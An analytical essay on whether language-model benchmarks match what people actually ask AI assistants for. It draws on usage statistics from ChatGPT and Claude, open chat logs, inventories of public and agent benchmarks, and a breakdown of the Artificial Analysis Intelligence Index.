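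In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Samuel Bowman and George Dahl are more hopeful. They agree that the benchmarks of the time were broken but think that better ones are possible. Their criterion is that if one system clearly beats another on a benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. This requires items that cover the full range of language in the chosen domain and every behaviour the task calls for. The items must also be free of accidental clues that let a model score well without the skill. Any clear gain on such a benchmark should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task.

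The two positions have more in common than they appear to, because Bowman and Dahl also tie each benchmark to a specific task and domain. Raji and colleagues mainly object to claims that go beyond those limits. Their criticism therefore only slightly weakens the case for using SQuAD to test how well a model finds answers in Wikipedia paragraphs, but it greatly weakens the case for using SQuAD to predict how well a model will serve OpenAI's customers.

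In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how common such weaknesses are. Their team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The designers of 12.3% took items only from datasets that were already available, and those of another 27.0% took some of their items that way. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling from a defined set of possible tasks. 81.3% used exact matching against a stored answer for at least part of the score. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers said it did.

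A convenient source of questions can distort a test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest for American school pupils that forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on them therefore wouldn't predict how it copes with large numbers. The review's coding of papers involved a fair amount of judgement. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also counts risky practices rather than wrong conclusions.

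Comparing models' scores across benchmarks can reveal that a test measures something other than what it is meant to. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including BBQ, a test of social bias. One BBQ item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy resembled their ranking on reasoning tests more than their ranking on other bias tests. A developer who reports a rise in BBQ accuracy as a fall in bias may only have made the model better at reading.

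### Why an unrepresentative test can still be useful

Defenders of closed benchmarks can make a good case that a test can be useful even if it consists of tasks people rarely do. Hardly anyone needs to read rows of unrelated letters from across a room, but an optician's chart is quick, gets harder line by line, and shows whether someone needs glasses.

The difficulty of a test's tasks affects how well it can separate models. A fair sample of real requests may include many that every current model handles well, and those don't help distinguish the models. According to Bowman and Dahl, a few thousand items are typically enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared ways to choose a small subset of a benchmark's tasks. Tasks of middling difficulty reproduced the models'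 ranking best, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means an identical order) and a worst case of 0.87. The correlation for random subsets fell as low as 0.54. Including hard tasks in their original proportions made the predictions worse. So a deliberately skewed sample can reproduce a ranking better than a representative one, but the ranking here came from the full benchmark, and nobody had shown that the full benchmark matched real use.

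Closed tests are also cheap enough for a developer to repeat throughout training, which would be slow and expensive with human graders. Even simple items are expensive to label in large numbers. Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour.

Separate tests of reading, legal knowledge and style could also help diagnose why a model fails. If a model writes a bad letter about the heating, the letter alone may not show whether the model misread the message, got the law wrong or just writes badly. Bowman and Dahl note that naturally occurring text often mixes language skill with factual knowledge, so a realistic sample can be a poor way to measure either. Sha and Zhao likewise consider narrowness a strength in a focused test such as MATH, and a fault only when people treat the test as comprehensive.

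Finally, an unrepresentative test may still rank models correctly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reviews the evidence on ImageNet, a test in which models name the object in a photograph. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet from scratch by the original method, models scored about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also carried over well to other image collections. This defence of unrepresentative tests needs such evidence, and there is less of it for language models. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the effects of changes at companies, compared its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes and found a correlation of 0.92. With so few models, the interval was wide (0.50 to 0.92), and leaving out two changes at US banks lowered the correlation to 0.73.

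The strength of this defence depends on the claim. It applies to narrow comparisons, such as that one model is better than another at school mathematics, or that a new training run has damaged reading comprehension. It also applies to claims that a model has a specific weakness, since a model that can't handle negation in a simple sentence is unlikely to handle it reliably in a tenant's letter. It applies to claims about which model will do better in use only if someone has checked the benchmark ranking against how the models perform in use.

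Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports inferences about how models rank much better than inferences about their error rates. Similarly, a score of 73% on MMLU is no reason to expect a model to answer 73% of users' requests well. A claim that a model is the best general assistant also needs to specify the target set of tasks and how much weight each one gets.

Benchmarks are less reliable for choosing between training methods than for choosing between finished models. A correlation between benchmark scores and open-ended instruction following across existing models reflects how developers have trained models so far, and a new method can break it, as RLHF did in 2022.

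Decisions to deploy a product are even further from the score. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) points out that they rest on a chain of claims that runs from the benchmark to a general ability, then to a product built on the model, and then to the work after a person has reviewed it. Each claim can have good evidence and the chain can still fail, because one study's conclusion isn't what the next study assumes. A test of legal questions with the source text supplied and a trial of lawyers checking AI-drafted memos both concern "legal work", but results on the first can't be used to predict results on the second unless someone has studied the connection. Reynolds cites companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools looked up real documents. When researchers tested the tools directly, they found hallucinations in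 more than 17% of queries.

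## What usage records show people asking for

Benchmark designers need to know how often people ask for each kind of task if they want to match the mix to real use. Developers can best measure this because they store the conversations, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now publish statistics from their records. These statistics cover far more people than OpenAI's 2022 use-case table did.

### ChatGPT in 2025

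For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took one user message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. After software removed personal details, a language model, GPT-5 mini, sorted each message into one of 24 categories, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. No person read the messages. The researchers also gave the model up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a message like "10 more" is unclear on its own.

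The table gives approximate shares for mid-2025.

| Topic | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | Plan workouts that suit my fitness and goals |
| Seeking information | 24% | What are the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon? |
| Writing | 24% | Make this email more formal |
| Multimedia | 7% | Create an image |
| Technical help | 5% | Help me debug this code |
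| Self-expression and other | 11% | Greetings, role play, personal reflection |

The top three topics made up nearly 80% of messages. Over the whole period, computer programming accounted for only 4.2%, while requests for tutoring or teaching accounted for 10.2%.

These topics don't divide neatly into closed and open-ended tasks, but the boundary between seeking information and practical guidance comes close. Chatterji and colleagues define seeking information as asking for facts that should be the same for every user, such as a marathon's qualifying times, and practical guidance as asking for help that depends on the user, such as a workout plan. If all information requests and technical help counted as closed, closed tasks would make up about 29% of messages. That is probably too high for those two topics, since they include requests for recipes and product suggestions, but it leaves out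 tutoring requests that are homework problems with one right answer. Most messages still seem to ask for something that can't be scored against a stored answer.

About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or otherwise work on text the user supplied, but in OpenAI's 2022 table, generating text was far more common than rewriting it. The two-thirds figure includes a category called "argument or summary generation", and some of those requests were probably for essays from scratch. Even so, a test made up only of requests for new poems and stories would miss most of what people want from a writing assistant. The tenant from the earlier example may well paste in an angry draft and ask for a calmer version. A good answer has to keep the facts and some of the tenant's voice.

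Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user hoped to get. They classed 49% as asking for information or advice, 40% as asking ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% as expressing a view or feeling without asking for anything. Messages of the last kind don't fit well in benchmarks, because a benchmark item normally needs a task.

In June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Most of the increase came from existing users changing their habits rather than from new users. Writing was more common at work, where it made up about 40% of messages.

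### ChatGPT by September 2026

OpenAI has since turned this work into a regular data release called OpenAI Signals. The October 2026 version uses a million messages a month from adults on individual plans, with the same classification instructions as the 2025 study. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the files and reported these shares:

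| | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Multimedia | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that information seeking made up about one message in five, roughly the same share as writing. Information seeking and technical help together made up about a quarter of messages, so the rough estimate for closed tasks is a little lower than in 2025.

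These figures are not directly comparable with those in the 2025 study. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026), also by Rijo, explains that OpenAI enlarged its monthly sample and restated the earlier months. The non-work share of 67.8% for September 2026 therefore does not show a fall from the 2025 study's 73%. Within the restated series, the non-work share rose by more than 19 points. That series puts work at 51.6% of messages in July 2024, whereas Chatterji and colleagues put it at 47% in June 2024. A gap of nearly five points between adjacent months suggests that such shares are imprecise.

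The multimedia category covers making and analysing images and other media. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that it reached 7.8% of messages in the second quarter of 2026, after OpenAI released a new image generator in April, and exceeded 10% in countries including Brazil and Colombia. By September it was nearly twice as common as technical help. A text-only benchmark has no multimedia items, so reweighting the items it does have can't make it cover these requests.

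Language is another gap. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. By contrast, more than 96% of the InstructGPT prompts were in English. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counts users by the language they use in the most messages, and the share of messages in English could still be above or below half.

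### Claude, and why it has more coding

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. In June 2026 Anthropic added a classifier that labels each conversation's main output as one of more than 30 types. It covered ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and technical work made up about a sixth.

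Outputs differed considerably between work and personal conversations. Of the work conversations, 20% produced a document or report and 9% an explanation. Of the personal ones, 6% produced a document, 25% an explanation and 22% a recommendation. Most outputs in both groups were open-ended, but a test weighted towards reports would represent work use much better than personal use.

Coding is clearly more common on Claude than on ChatGPT, but the best-known comparison exaggerates the difference. Chatterji and colleagues compare programming's 4.2% share of all ChatGPT messages with an earlier Anthropic figure of 33%, which is a share of work-related conversations only. Among ChatGPT's work-related messages, technical help made up just over 10% in July 2025, and that category includes mathematics and data analysis as well as programming. On a similar basis, coding's share is at least three times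 as large on Claude, rather than eight times.

Part of the remaining gap comes from who uses each product. Anthropic (2026) describes a typical adoption curve in which early users favour specialised, valuable tasks such as coding, and later users bring a much wider range. Claude has a smaller, more technical group of users, and its use is broadening in the same way. In February 2026, 44% of the newest users' conversations were about personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. The tasks most associated with long-standing users included AI research and managing code, while newer users asked for haikus and sports scores.

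The rest of the gap depends on which products the companies count. Anthropic reports that coding has been moving from its chat website to its API, where its coding agent, Claude Code, accounts for a large share of the traffic. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on the website and rose by 14% in the API. OpenAI leaves its own coding agent, Codex, out of Signals, and *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) says that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. The 4.6% for technical help in September 2026 therefore covers only ChatGPT and is very weak evidence of how much code people write with OpenAI's models.

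Even in Claude usage alone, the share of coding depends on how it is defined. In February 2026, 35% of conversations on the website involved tasks from computing and mathematical occupations. The June report's figure of about a sixth covers conversations whose main output was code or technical work. The dates and products differ slightly, but much of the gap probably comes from the categories. For example, a programmer who asks why a program crashes is doing a computing task, but the main output may be an explanation.

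### What counts as one request

The shares above mostly count messages or conversations, and other units would give different results. Anthropic also measured tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, including its internal reasoning. Among work conversations, building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median.

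Suppose 90 people ask for explanations and 10 build apps. If each explanation uses 0.2 units of tokens and each app uses 3, the explanations use 18 units in total and the apps use 30. Explanations are 90% of the conversations but only 37.5% of the tokens. Token counts are the right measure for a company tracking its computing costs, but a benchmark weighted by tokens would give most of its weight to the ten people building apps.

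Counting API calls tilts the result further towards code. Claude Code splits a job into many smaller calls, which Anthropic's system labels as distinct tasks, so one afternoon of programming can count many times. Chatterji and colleagues, by contrast, took one message from each sampled conversation, so a long exchange was no more likely to be included than a single question. Their weights corrected for the total number of messages on each day, but they do not describe any correction for conversation length.

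Conversation length also affects what a realistic test item looks like. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, whereas the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single prompt from a person. A benchmark that gives the model one prompt and scores one answer resembles the Claude Code session, so it can't test whether a model applies new corrections without undoing earlier ones.

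What people ask for also varies by day of the week and time of year. On Claude, personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Around the US tax deadline in April 2026, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic's earlier reports each used a seven-day sample, which balances weekdays and weekends but could easily coincide with a tax deadline or a school holiday.

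### What company records leave out

The published records omit some groups of users. Chatterji and colleagues excluded people who had opted out of having their messages used for training, people who gave their age as under 18, logged-out ChatGPT users, and deleted conversations. People with a confidential problem have more reason than most to opt out or delete their conversations, so legal and medical requests may be undercounted. The records also omit business, enterprise and education accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges that the exclusion of enterprise accounts and Codex "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases".

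The labels come from language models, which make mistakes. Chatterji and colleagues compared the model's labels with human labels on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. In the blog post *How People Use ChatGPT*, Thoughtful Technologist objects that this check used only 149 conversations and that the human labelers often disagreed with each other. If programming were as rare in that sample as it is on ChatGPT, about six of the conversations would involve it.

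Errors distort small categories most. Let p be the true share of a topic, a the share of its messages that the classifier recognises, and b the share of other messages that it wrongly assigns to the topic. Then

reported share = a × p + b × (1 − p)

If 4% of messages are about a topic, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of those but also assigns the topic to 1% of other messages, the reported share is about 4.6%. If it mislabels 3% of other messages, the reported share rises to 6.5%. For a topic with a true share of 30%, the same increase in mislabelling raises the reported share only from 27.7% to 29.1%. The finding that guidance, information and writing dominate ChatGPT use is therefore much more reliable than any exact figure for programming. OpenAI also adds random noise to the Signals figures to protect privacy, which has little effect on worldwide shares but makes those for small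 groups less reliable.

People only ask for what they think a model can do, which is a harder limit to correct for. Image requests on ChatGPT jumped in April 2025, after OpenAI released a new image generator, and settled at a higher level than before, though people had presumably wanted pictures before the release. OpenAI also found that users had tried twice as many distinct tasks six months after signing up as they had at the start, so a record of a newcomer's first month would miss half of what that person later tried.

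How often people make a request is also a poor guide to where models need to improve. Chatterji and colleagues used another classifier to guess from a user's next message whether the answer had satisfied them. Good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one for self-expression, but by 2.7 to one for technical help and 1.7 to one for multimedia. These ratios are rough, because many users never react and some may reply politely to a poor answer. But they suggest that a test weighted by frequency would give little weight to the two topics where users seemed least satisfied.

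### The open logs

Building a test requires the messages themselves, which the companies keep private, rather than a statistic such as the 21.4% of messages that concern writing. Even the detailed release that accompanies OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), which sorts work requests into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries, consists of statistics. Researchers who need real prompts therefore use open logs, and two of the most widely used are WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

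WildChat's creators offered free access to OpenAI's models through a chatbot to users who agreed to let them collect and publish the conversations. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) describes a version with a million queries from April 2023 to May 2024. Users didn't need an account, so researchers use anonymised IP addresses to tell them apart, although a whole office may share one address and one person may have several.

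LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. LMSYS, a research group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, collected them on a free website where visitors could try different developers' models and compare their answers. Some visitors came to test the models, so they had reason to type riddles and trick questions they didn't need answered.

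Both groups of contributors used a research project's chatbot and agreed to have their words published. That probably attracts enthusiasts and people who want free access to a strong model, and puts off people with private problems. Someone writing to a landlord, for example, may not want their address and rent arrears in a public dataset. The company records also have gaps, but they are drawn from the product's ordinary users. The open logs are also older, from before image requests became common on ChatGPT.

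Anyone can read public chat logs such as WildChat. Researchers can check a label against the message, see how people phrase things, and run the same prompts through a new model. Chatterji and colleagues published labels for 100,000 WildChat messages, so outsiders can examine how their classifier behaves without seeing private ChatGPT data.

### How prompts drift

Seegmiller and Preum used WildChat to study how much prompts change and whether those changes affect models. They chose it partly because its records include the time and place of each query, which other prompt collections lack. They used only English prompts and only the opening message of each conversation.

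One analysis of WildChat sorted prompts by date into 12 periods and compared earlier prompts with later ones using MAUVE. MAUVE measures how much two collections of text overlap, based on how often similar kinds of text occur in each, and a score near 0 means they are very different. The average score was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, but only 0.05 between prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo. So location made much more difference than a gap of some months, at least in this dataset. A few heavy users could account for many of one place's prompts, which would make places look more different than their residents are.

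Seegmiller and Preum next trained pairs of models on equal amounts of data. One model in each pair learned from prompts and answers up to some date, and the other also learned from the later period used to test both. GPT-4o then chose the better answer to each of 100 test prompts. In one comparison, a model trained on the first few periods lost to the up-to-date model on 53% of prompts from period 7 and tied on 15%. Performance got worse as the gap between the training and test periods grew. Across all 192 comparisons, which also covered differences between places and between user groups, the model without matching data lost 73% of the time on average. In comparisons between user groups, such as early light users and late heavy ones, it lost 88% of the time.

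A loss rate of 73% does not measure how much worse the answers were. The training answers came from various OpenAI models, which may have differed between periods and groups. A model trained on matching data could therefore have learned the style of answer that went with the test prompts, as well as how to handle the prompts. The trained models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and learned from much less varied data than a commercial assistant does. The experiment is good evidence that prompts change, but weaker evidence that the change would do much harm to a leading model.

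Drift matters for a benchmark even if models handle it well, because the right topic weights change. In the Signals data, the share of writing fell by 12.7 percentage points between July 2024 and September 2026, and the share of technical help fell by 8.9. A test weighted to match ChatGPT use in July 2024 would therefore have had at least 21.6% of its weight on the wrong topics by September 2026. If a model scored 20 points lower on the topics that grew than on these two, updating the weights would lower its overall score by about four points, even though the model had not changed.

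## What inventories of public benchmarks show

Comparing benchmarks with actual use requires an inventory of the benchmarks as well as usage records. Researchers have made such inventories, sorting whole datasets or individual items by type of task.

### Public datasets in 2023

*The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang et al., 2023) compared 2,911 datasets from Hugging Face, a website where researchers publish models and data, with 94,145 samples of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The conversations came from ShareGPT, a collection that people added to through a browser extension. (Siru Ouyang, the lead author, is not the Ouyang of the InstructGPT paper.)

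More than two-thirds of the datasets were for question answering or text classification, and over 80% took their text from Wikipedia or the news. The users mostly wanted free-form text. Help with writing accounted for 21.3% of the samples and help with coding for 19.9%. About another 23% fell into six kinds of request that research had neglected or had studied in a very different form.

| Request | Share of samples | What a user asked for | What earlier research studied |
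|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 7.3% | How Robert Frost uses metaphor in a poem | Picking which of 25 types of risk a financial report describes |
| Evaluation | 4% | Marks out of 100 for a CV | Formulas for scoring summaries and translations |
| Discussion | 3.8% | Whether to help local or overseas charities | Debates in set fields such as politics |
| Advice | 3% | Whether to worry about a father's threats | Consultation programs for fields such as health |
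| Planning | 2.7% | A route from London to Nice in an electric car, with at most five hours' driving a day | Arranging blocks |
| Design | 2.5% | Logo ideas for a new company | Database layouts |

The last column matters because it shows what a count of task names would miss. A dataset called "analysis" can have almost nothing in common with a request for analysis except the label.

For each conversation sample, GPT-4 named the subject, summarised the request in a sentence and then made up a label for the type of task. This produced 13,783 labels, many of them near-duplicates such as "cooking tips" and "cooking advice". The researchers merged these using fixed rules, the similarity of the summaries and a check by hand. Three graduate students also marked the original labels for 100 samples. They found none incorrect and gave an average of 1.76 out of 2, so about a quarter of the marks were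 for partly correct labels. Their marking did little to test the merging, which could easily have moved a small category such as design by a percentage point but could hardly have made the users' requests look like the datasets.

The conversations are a bigger weakness because people chose which ones to upload, and probably favoured impressive or funny ones over embarrassing ones. The copy that Siru Ouyang and colleagues used also split long conversations into pieces, turning about 51,000 conversations into 94,000 samples, so a long session could count several times. Both the selection and the splitting probably favour programmers. Coding's share was nearly five times the 4.2% that OpenAI later found for programming in its own records, although some of that difference may come from a change in who uses ChatGPT.

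### A measure of the gap

A simple way to put a number on a mismatch is total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |p_t − q_t|

Here p_t is the share of task type t in the tests and q_t is its share in use. The distance is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no task type in common. It equals the share of the tests' weight that would have to move to other task types to match use.

Suppose there are only two types, with question answering and classification in one and everything else in the other. The first type made up about 67% of the Hugging Face datasets and about 18% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers in 2022. The distance is

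½ (|0.67 − 0.18| + |0.33 − 0.82|) = 0.49

so about half the weight would have to move. The distance also limits how much the wrong mix can change a model's average score. The change is at most TV times the gap between the model's best and worst task types. For model X in the earlier example, with scores of 80 and 50, that is 0.49 × 30, or 14.7 points.

Broad categories can hide part of a mismatch. If all the other datasets were about poems and all the other prompts asked for letters, the two-type distance would still be 0.49, but counting poems and letters separately would raise the distance to 0.82. Merging categories never increases the distance, so 0.49 is a minimum for these two sources.

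Counting datasets can mislead because datasets vary in size. Suppose a collection has two question-answering datasets with 1,000 items each and one writing dataset with 8,000. Question answering makes up 67% of the datasets but only 20% of the items. Neither count reflects how much attention each dataset gets, so a forgotten dataset on Hugging Face can count as much as SQuAD. Many public datasets are also meant for training and are never used as tests. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a more detailed catalogue, BenchHub, which labels individual items by skill, subject and cultural setting, and whole datasets by the form of answer they require, from yes/no to free text. With these labels, an evaluator can count items and deliberately choose a mix.

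### Everyday requests

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, listed about 20 benchmarks that seven companies cite in their release notes, so their inventory excludes forgotten datasets. To work out what people need, they grouped job tasks from a survey of Danish workers into six capabilities. They then assigned the 100 most common tasks in Anthropic's usage data to one or more of these capabilities.

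| Capability | Share of use | Example | Benchmarks they matched to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Write efficient code | Several, including SWE-bench Verified |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | Check an email for tone and clarity | None |
| Generation | 25.5% | Write an "About Us" page for a bakery | Two, after a wider search |
| Information retrieval | 16.6% | Find the price of mangoes in Australia | Several, including MMLU |
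| Summarization | 16.6% | Summarise an author's main arguments | Two |
| Data structuring | 4.0% | Change references from Chicago to APA style | None |

The shares add up to about 187% because one task can need several capabilities. This overlap makes the gap for reviewing work look larger than it is. Correcting software faults counts as both technical assistance and reviewing, and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes reported problems in real programs, surely tests some of the same skill. The table's "none" is more convincing for emails and essays. The table overstates coverage of summarization, because one of the two benchmarks it lists, MRCR, tests whether a model can find planted pieces of information in a long artificial text. A model could do that well and still write poor summaries.

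Miller and Tang made all these assignments themselves, and coding makes up a large share of the data from Claude, but neither fact accounts for the weak coverage of generation. The wider search found only WritingBench, which covers several kinds of writing, and the creative-writing section of Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers.

Huber and Niklaus (2025) reached a similar result using a different method, according to *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025). They matched benchmarks to Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that runs from remembering through applying and evaluating to creating, and found significant gaps at the higher levels.

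*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* labelled and compared about 6,000 real queries, half of them from members of the French public using a climate chatbot, and about 3,000 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points higher than its share of the queries, so the total variation distance between the two topic mixes is at least 0.63. About 60% of the benchmark's questions were meant to look up a fact, compared with only about 20% of the users' queries. Users more often wanted advice or help with practical writing.

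The differences in purpose and in form of answer remained when the study compared only questions about atmospheric science, so any tendency of that topic to involve more facts does not fully explain them. Reweighting ClimaQA by topic would therefore not make it resemble what people ask.

Both sets of benchmark questions are parts of ClimaQA, a graduate-level science test that was unlikely to include questions about energy policy. The result is strong evidence about ClimaQA but much weaker evidence about climate benchmarks in general.

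### Agent benchmarks and paid work

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared agent benchmarks with the US labour market by having GPT-5 match the benchmarks' tasks to O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and work activities. In a check of 90 tasks, two human annotators and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

Some of the 43 benchmarks are large and repetitive. WebShop alone has 12,251 shopping tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore drew tasks from each large benchmark until new ones added little variety, which cut the total from 72,342 to 10,288. This keeps WebShop from dominating the total, but it also makes the reported mix closer to an average over benchmarks than to a count of every task.

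The sampled tasks produced 19,179 matches to broad fields of work, with some tasks matching more than one field. Management accounts for 1.4% of the matches and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* cites a chart in the study that shows 8,622 matches, or 45%, for computing and mathematics. That field has 7.6% of US employment, so the distance between the match and employment shares is about 0.37 when all other fields are grouped together. The Decoder's claim that agent development targets the field "almost exclusively" is too strong for a share of 45%.

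The same article cites an Anthropic analysis in which software development accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that agents made through its public API. Tool calls aren't tasks, and the categories differ, but by that standard the benchmarks' 45% looks about right. So agent benchmarks match the jobs people have poorly, but may match the work people currently give to agents fairly well. But the benchmarks may also influence what work people give to agents. Developers improve what they test, and people use agents where agents work well, so a lack of legal tests could help cause a lack of legal use.

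A benchmark's size is a poor indicator of its breadth. GDPval's 220 tasks span 47.8% of the occupational categories in the study, while SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks span 13.0%.

Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, made a wider inventory for a bank choosing between models. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, matched 452 publicly reported benchmarks to O*NET's 41 general work activities, and those activities to 38 areas of banking. Only 24 of the activities had any benchmark. More than 300 benchmarks involved processing information, and more than 300 involved making decisions and solving problems. The 17 activities with none include operating vehicles, which hardly matters for a language model, but also coaching people and resolving conflicts, which people can ask an assistant to help with. For example, a manager might ask how to tell a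 colleague that their work is not good enough.

Wang and colleagues used the same 41 activities and found that their 43 benchmarks covered 35 of them (85.4%), while Hudson's 452 benchmarks covered 24. Differences in method probably explain most of why the smaller set covered more. Hudson assigned whole benchmarks to activities, whereas Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 assign individual tasks, so an activity could count as covered even if it appeared in only a few tasks. Their 43 benchmarks also include simulations of social situations and physical work. Because a single item can be enough for an activity to count as covered, coverage figures are a weak guide to how well a set of benchmarks measures that activity.

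Even the lower figure may be too high. Hudson counts MMLU as evidence about "judging the qualities of objects, services, or people", but a model can answer MMLU's multiple-choice questions correctly without assessing a real product or person. Hudson calls the assignments a candidate set and recommends using the scores only to narrow down a list of models before a bank runs its own tests.

### Coding tests that settle the requirements first

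Even in coding, the best-covered kind of work, none of the 26 public benchmarks in one survey has tasks that require the model to judge whether the requested behaviour is a good idea. The survey appears in the paper that introduces *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software design, and covers the coding benchmarks reported in 39 model releases from six developers between October 2025 and October 2026. In 24 of the benchmarks, each task states the required behaviour in advance and the grading checks whether the model's work achieves it. Of the other two, one has questions about existing code and the other, CursorBench, includes some code review.

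The survey also counts how often each benchmark appears, which most inventories do not. Terminal-Bench, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands, appears in 34 of the 39 releases, while eight of the 26 benchmarks appear in only one. Benchmarks that fix the behaviour make up 92% of the 26 and about 94% of the reported results, counting each appearance separately, so their large share doesn't depend on rarely used tests.

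A benchmark can fix the behaviour it asks for and still allow many good answers. WebDev Arena is among the 24 because a user's prompt states what to build, but a request to clone WhatsApp's interface leaves hundreds of choices open, and people vote on the results. In all 24, someone has already decided what to make. A person who asks an assistant for "an app to keep track of who owes what in our flat" has not decided, and a good answer might begin by pointing out that the flatmates need a way to dispute an entry. *SLR-Eval* tests a professional version of this skill, using design proposals that experts had criticised, so its creators had a reason to look for the gap. However, their table gives the basis for each classification, so readers can easily check the count.

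Ease of grading also affects which benchmarks get into an inventory. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) searched 168 benchmarks for faulty tasks. The collection has 24 benchmarks for coding, 14 for mathematics and none for creative writing. They excluded creative writing benchmarks because their method needs a verifiable answer, which a standard such as "a panel of humans liked this output" does not provide. The absence of these benchmarks from the collection is therefore not evidence that researchers don't test creative writing.

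### What one composite index contains

Many people see benchmarks only through a single combined score, such as the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their developers. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | Weight | What the model produces | Scoring |
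|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Files for a business project | Rubrics, and comparisons with other models' files |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Actions in simulated office software | Program checks the result |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Written answer about long documents | Rubric; every criterion must pass |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to open-source software | Program tests and a rubric |
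| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Completed computer tasks | Program tests |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Completed research tasks | Program tests |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Number, formula or code | Grading server |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Short factual answer | Comparison with a stored answer; separate credit for not inventing answers |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer to an expert-level question | Comparison with a stored answer |

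Each AA-Briefcase task belongs to a simulated project lasting several weeks, with thousands of source files such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. The model has to find the relevant information and produce finished documents, whereas GLUE only requires one-word categories. Part of the score depends on how model judges rate the quality of the analysis and presentation. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks on 4,592 pages of professional documents, with nearly 13 criteria per task. A model must meet every criterion to pass a task, so one that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about half the tasks.

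Three tests, which carry 35% of the weight, are scored at least partly with rubrics or comparisons of quality. The other 65% is for tests scored by a program or against a stored answer. Some of these tests still leave the model a lot of freedom, since it can write very different programs that pass the same checks.

The index doesn't test everyday advice or personal writing, so a model that wrote poor letters to landlords could still rank first. Practical guidance and writing together made up 49.5% of ChatGPT messages in September 2026. Even if the index's whole knowledge-work category counted as practical guidance or writing, the total variation distance between the index's weights and the mix of ChatGPT messages would be at least 0.245. The index would be much closer to the needs of a company that wants software built and reports written. Artificial Analysis describes the suite as primarily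 in English, and no other language has its own weight.

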